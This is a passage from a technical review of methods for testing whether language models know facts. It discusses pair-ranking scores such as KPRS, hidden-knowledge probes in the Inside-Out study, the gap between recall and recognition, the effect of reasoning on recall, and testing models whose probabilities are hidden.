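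Vamvas and Sennrich explain the difference by how far each pair lies from what the model would write itself. Their score is the mean log-probability per token, as in KPRS. If ŷ is the model's own translation, then

discrepancy = average of [score(ŷ) − the higher of the two scores in the pair]

The discrepancy for the distilled models was 2.5 to 2.8 on the human pairs and 0.7 to 1.1 on the machine pairs. The measure works best for comparing test sets on one model, because different models' scores may not be on the same scale.

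One sentence shows how the false alarms arise. In the English text, a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. The human translator used "Personalie" for the appointment, a word to which the distilled model assigned a low probability, and this correct version scored −3.61. Replacing "Personalie" with "Ding" raised the score to −2.34, so the test recorded a fault. Amazon's translation used the same words as the model's own and scored −0.09, while the version with "Ding" scored −1.25.

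Some of the improvement may come from easier test items. Vamvas and Sennrich kept a machine translation only if they could check it against the human one, which cut the "un-" pairs from 408 to 180 and the genitive pairs from 3,404 to 635. The vague-noun set stayed almost the same size (18,647 human pairs and 18,659 machine pairs), but apparent errors there fell by three-quarters.

### What this means for human-written dialogue

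KPRS pairs, like the human translation pairs, start from text that a person wrote. When two responses share an opening, its score cancels in the comparison, but the model's score for the value that follows still depends on that opening. If the model would never have begun a reply that way, the value it scores higher may be a poor predictor of what it would generate on its own.

The problem is probably smaller for KPRS than for the distilled translation models. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned BART on replies by the same group of workers, whereas the distilled models were trained on machine translations. A tester could check this by having BART reply to each dialogue and calculating the discrepancy. If BART's wrong choices were mostly in the pairs furthest from its own replies, the workers' wording would be a more likely cause than missing facts.

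For dialogue, Vamvas and Sennrich suggest round-trip translation, in which a program translates each reply into another language and back to make it more like machine text. A tester would have to make sure that this didn't change names and phone numbers. Building the pairs from the tested model's own replies looks simpler, but the test would then only repeat the results of free generation. The value in such a reply is usually the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it would win almost every comparison.

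Human-written pairs are still useful for testing how a model handles text it would not produce. This use is closer to the purpose of KPRS, which is to test whether a stored fact is accessible in a real conversation. The translation results are therefore mainly a reason not to use a KPRS score to predict how often a deployed system will give tourists a wrong address.

### Recognising a fact before stating it

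A model that is learning a fact may be able to recognise it before it can state it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with ten differently worded sentences for each. During training, they asked the models open questions ("What is the cure?") and questions that proposed a right or wrong answer. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could supply answers themselves, and at some stages they judged well above chance while answering almost no open questions correctly.

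The researchers then continued training on unrelated facts. Accuracy on open questions collapsed, while accuracy at judging proposed answers fell more slowly and levelled off higher. The models judged answers by reasoning and writing out a verdict, so the result may not hold for tests that compare probabilities. If it does, a model should keep the ability to choose a fact longer than the ability to generate it. Seq-BART chose no better than plain BART overall after its dialogue training, which would then suggest that the facts were badly damaged or had been poorly learned.

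After Davidson and colleagues updated a fact by replacing the answer in every training sentence, the models gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and the new answer when asked about each. A test that made the models choose between the two would record only the chosen answer and miss that they accepted both.

The gap also appears in much stronger models. When asked about basketball games from 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50 per cent of open questions, accepted 80 per cent of right scores and rejected 88 per cent of wrong ones. If those judgements are independent, then when two people dispute a score and one of them is right, the model accepts the right score and rejects the wrong one about 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88).

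A model can score lower in free writing than in selection partly because the marker rejects correct answers for their form. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but, according to an exact-match marker, incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3 per cent of them, the problem was the answer's format or length. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered correct answers to 90 per cent of the 300.

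### Knowledge as the share of pairs won

One pair per fact is a thin sample of all the comparisons a tester could make. *Inside-Out*, the study by Gekhman and colleagues, measures knowledge, K, over many pairs. For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers, including different wordings of the same one, and W the set of plausible wrong answers. If S(q, a) is the score of answer a, then

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| · |W|)

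where a comes from A and w from W. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used only one. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and 0 otherwise.

The definition does not specify where the scores come from, so it can be used to compare what a model expresses with what it holds internally. Gekhman and colleagues used three scores that depend only on the model's output: the product of the token probabilities, its length-normalised form, and P(True), the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked about it.

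The fourth score came from a linear classifier applied to the model's hidden states after the question and the answer. If the classifier ranks answers better than all three output scores, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each question had a single right answer that was hard to guess. For each one, the researchers took the model's default answer and sampled 1,000 more, and another language model graded them all. For 64 per cent of the questions, none of the answers exactly matched the listed right answer, so they added it by hand.

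### Eight pairs about one bus

The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" could mislead a model because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma's scores for six answers, of which the first two are correct.

| Answer | Product of probabilities | Length-normalised | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
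| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By the product of probabilities, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so the correct answer wins three pairs. With length normalisation, "BMW Group" scores just above "Volvo", so "Volvo" wins one pair fewer. The figures are consistent with "Volvo" being two tokens long and "BMW Group" three, so this is the disagreement between sum and mean again. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a win.

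A test with a single pair could have given either result for this fact. All four scores would have been right for "Volvo" against "BMW engines", but only the classifier would have been right for "Volvo" against "BMW". KPRS uses the length-normalised score, which is right in two of the eight pairs, and KPRS's filter would make the harder pairs more likely.

### The gap between the classifier and the output

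The classifier had the highest average K for every combination of the three models and four kinds of question. On average it beat the best output score by a relative 40 per cent (for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50), but the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. P(True) was the best output score throughout, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them, as in the experiments with invented facts.

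For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues report that for 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when they counted only cases where the model had generated no wording of the right answer and the answer's probability was below 0.01.

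They also had the classifier pick the best of the 1,000 answers. The models' default answers were right for 21.2 per cent of questions, the most probable sampled answer for 22.3 per cent, and the classifier's choice for 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the missing right answers to the list, the classifier's accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent. Most of the potential gain was therefore unavailable, because the models did not generate the right answers that the classifier would have picked.

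### Whether the classifier reads something the model can use

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's stored facts. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the training data. They also trained only on questions the model had answered correctly by default, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at random. Otherwise the classifier might have learned which questions are easy for the model instead of which answers are right.

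This choice creates another possible shortcut. The correct training answers were the model's default answers and the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling, so a classifier could learn to prefer answers to which the model gives a high probability. But that preference cannot explain why the classifier ranked first some answers that the model almost never generates. A preference for well-formed names could explain some of those cases, because the added answers came from a curated database and the others from sampling. One could test this by adding candidates that correctly answer other questions of the same kind, which would be equally well formed but wrong. Sok and colleagues used nearly the same control with first tokens, and a modest preference for the correct first token remained.

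Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most reported hidden knowledge is already present in the output. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Only half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A classifier trained on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, while the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUC of 0.887 without any training. These scores ranked the conclusions well, but the cut-off between the two answers was in the wrong place, and moving it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's lead over the output shrank to 0.008.

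This is a serious objection to studies that compare a classifier with a model's written verdicts, but it applies less to *Inside-Out*. K only compares answers with each other, so adding the same amount to every P(True) score for a question would leave it unchanged. A misplaced cut-off therefore can't produce the 40 per cent gap. It can't affect KPRS either, which depends only on which of two replies scores higher. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and maze puzzles, where a model works out the answer, and the results may differ for facts it has to recall.

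More troublingly, they also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted which conclusions were correct at least as well as hidden states did. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the hidden states. The answers in *Inside-Out* are mostly short names, which leaves less room for such clues, but a comparison with a classifier that uses only the text would show how much these clues contribute.

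A further check is to train the classifier on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could predict from the question alone if a model would answer correctly. On trivia and similar questions, classifiers trained on another model's states did about as well as those trained on the model's own in two of three cases. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80 per cent of the questions. On the rest, classifiers using the model's own states had an advantage of about 5 per cent. They had no advantage for mathematics.

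Some of what a classifier finds is therefore specific to the model, at least for facts, but the rest may be general information about the question. The same comparison would be useful for *Inside-Out*, because if Llama's states ranked the answers about the Volvo B58 as well as Gemma's did, a perfect score would be weak evidence about what Gemma in particular had stored. *LUMOS* (2026) points out another weakness of such studies: they rarely check what the model saw in training.

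A classifier that can read a stored fact doesn't show that the model uses it. Behavioural tests give better evidence of use. Given only the first token of an answer, models completed many answers they had missed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model's own rare correct answers, and the model then directly gave answers that had been very improbable. According to the paper, the training supplied no new facts, so the old weights must already have contained something usable. However, the method can reward only answers that the model produces at least occasionally, which excludes those that never came up in 1,000 samples.

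### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues approached the same problem without looking inside the model, which let them test commercial systems. Their test of encoding supplied the original passage, and the model either completed it or answered a question placed after it. For each question, they sampled eight answers and required more than half of the clear ones to be correct. They measured encoding without thinking (intermediate reasoning), so that a model couldn't work the answer out, and measured knowledge both with and without thinking.

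This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Without thinking, the strongest models could not recall between a quarter and a third of the facts; with thinking, this fell to 11 or 12 per cent. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. This difference is good evidence that the two tests measure a real distinction, since better guessing in general should have helped with both groups.

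The size of the recall gap depends partly on the definitions. Encoding requires success on either of two tasks, while knowledge requires success on all four ordinary questions. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing any task, with or without the original passage, and the results were independent. It would count as having encoded 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent, of the facts and as knowing 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. These figures are close to the real ones, even though this hypothetical model recalls facts equally well in every context. Real results are not independent, because a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the next, so the definitions create a smaller gap than in this example. Still, the gap of a quarter to a third does not measure the share of facts that a model cannot recall when the context changes. The difference in recall between rare and popular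 facts is safer evidence, because the same definitions apply to both.

Another comparison is relevant to the KPRS adapters, which were trained in only one direction, from a restaurant's name to its attributes. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the original text and 74 per cent when it ran backwards. In multiple-choice form, backward questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. If BART behaves similarly, one-way training should hurt free writing more than KPRS scores, which makes it a weaker explanation for the KPRS errors on restaurants. However, BART is a far smaller model, and KPRS never presents the two replies side by side.

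The researchers suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may be recalled only in some contexts, so the right prompt would bring it out. If so, the classifier's lead in *Inside-Out* results partly from asking each question in only one way.

### Models that reason before they answer

KPRS scores each reply immediately after the dialogue, in a single pass. Many current models write out reasoning first, and this changes which facts they can use. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with simple facts, which need no working out. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another, so the extra computation helped even though the text was meaningless.

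Meaningful reasoning helped more. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the other kings. When the researchers extracted such related facts, removed any that gave away the answer and supplied the rest as context, accuracy improved even with reasoning switched off. False facts lowered accuracy. On the first set of questions, the final answer was correct after 41.4 per cent of reasoning texts whose facts were all true and after 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. Question difficulty explains part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained between reasoning texts for the same question.

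Not every study finds that reasoning improves recall. Davidson and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 and saw no meaningful change in their accuracy on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They compared levels of effort, whereas the other studies compared reasoning with no reasoning, so most of the benefit may come from the first few hundred tokens. There may also be few related facts that could lead a model to a share price on a given day. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested obscure facts with several documented versions, found that reasoning made recall more complete in some leading models, but not consistently. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes that models trained to reason do not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, although further training can improve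 this.

For a model that reasons first, the probability of a reply r after a conversation c is an average over all the reasoning texts z that it might write:

P(r | c) = Σ P(z | c) · P(r | c, z)

A single-pass score replaces this sum with the one term in which the reasoning is empty, so it measures only direct recall. Calderon and colleagues estimate that the leading models need thinking to recall 10 to 20 per cent of facts, so a model that chooses wrongly in a single pass could easily still state the fact correctly in normal use.

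A tester with access to the probabilities can estimate the sum by sampling several reasoning texts, scoring both replies after each, and averaging the probabilities, as in the formula. Averaging the logarithms instead can favour the other reply. Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.60 after one reasoning text and 0.01 after two others, while the distractor has 0.10 after all three. The average probabilities are 0.21 and 0.10, which favour the reference. The average logarithms are −3.24 and −2.30, which favour the distractor.

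This estimate also has a drawback. Once the reasoning names one of the two departure times, the reply that repeats it becomes almost certain, and comparing the replies mostly measures what the model just wrote. If the reasoning names a time that is in neither reply, both become very improbable and the difference between them means little. In both cases, the contrastive test becomes an indirect test of generation. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text would avoid this, because filler gives the model more computation without letting it state a time, but it recovers only part of the benefit of reasoning.

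### Models that withhold their token probabilities

Testers need a different method when a model's token probabilities are unavailable. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks answer options by length-normalised log-likelihood for open models but uses written answers for closed ones. Because the tests differ, a difference in results between an open and a closed model may reflect the method.

If the values are fairly common, a tester can sample many replies and count how often each value appears instead of using probabilities. This becomes impractical for rare values. A value with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 replies (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so counting can't rank two such values, but likelihood scores can. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the researchers could still compare that value's likelihood score with the others. With only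 eight replies, even a value with a probability of 0.20 fails to appear 17 per cent of the time.

The tester can also show the model both replies and ask which is true. The prompt then contains the right value, and the model can compare it with the wrong one. Its choice may also depend on the order of the replies. Calderon and colleagues reduced the effect of order in their four-option questions by shuffling the options so that the right answer appeared in each position twice over eight attempts. A model that always picked the first option would then score 25 per cent, the same as guessing.
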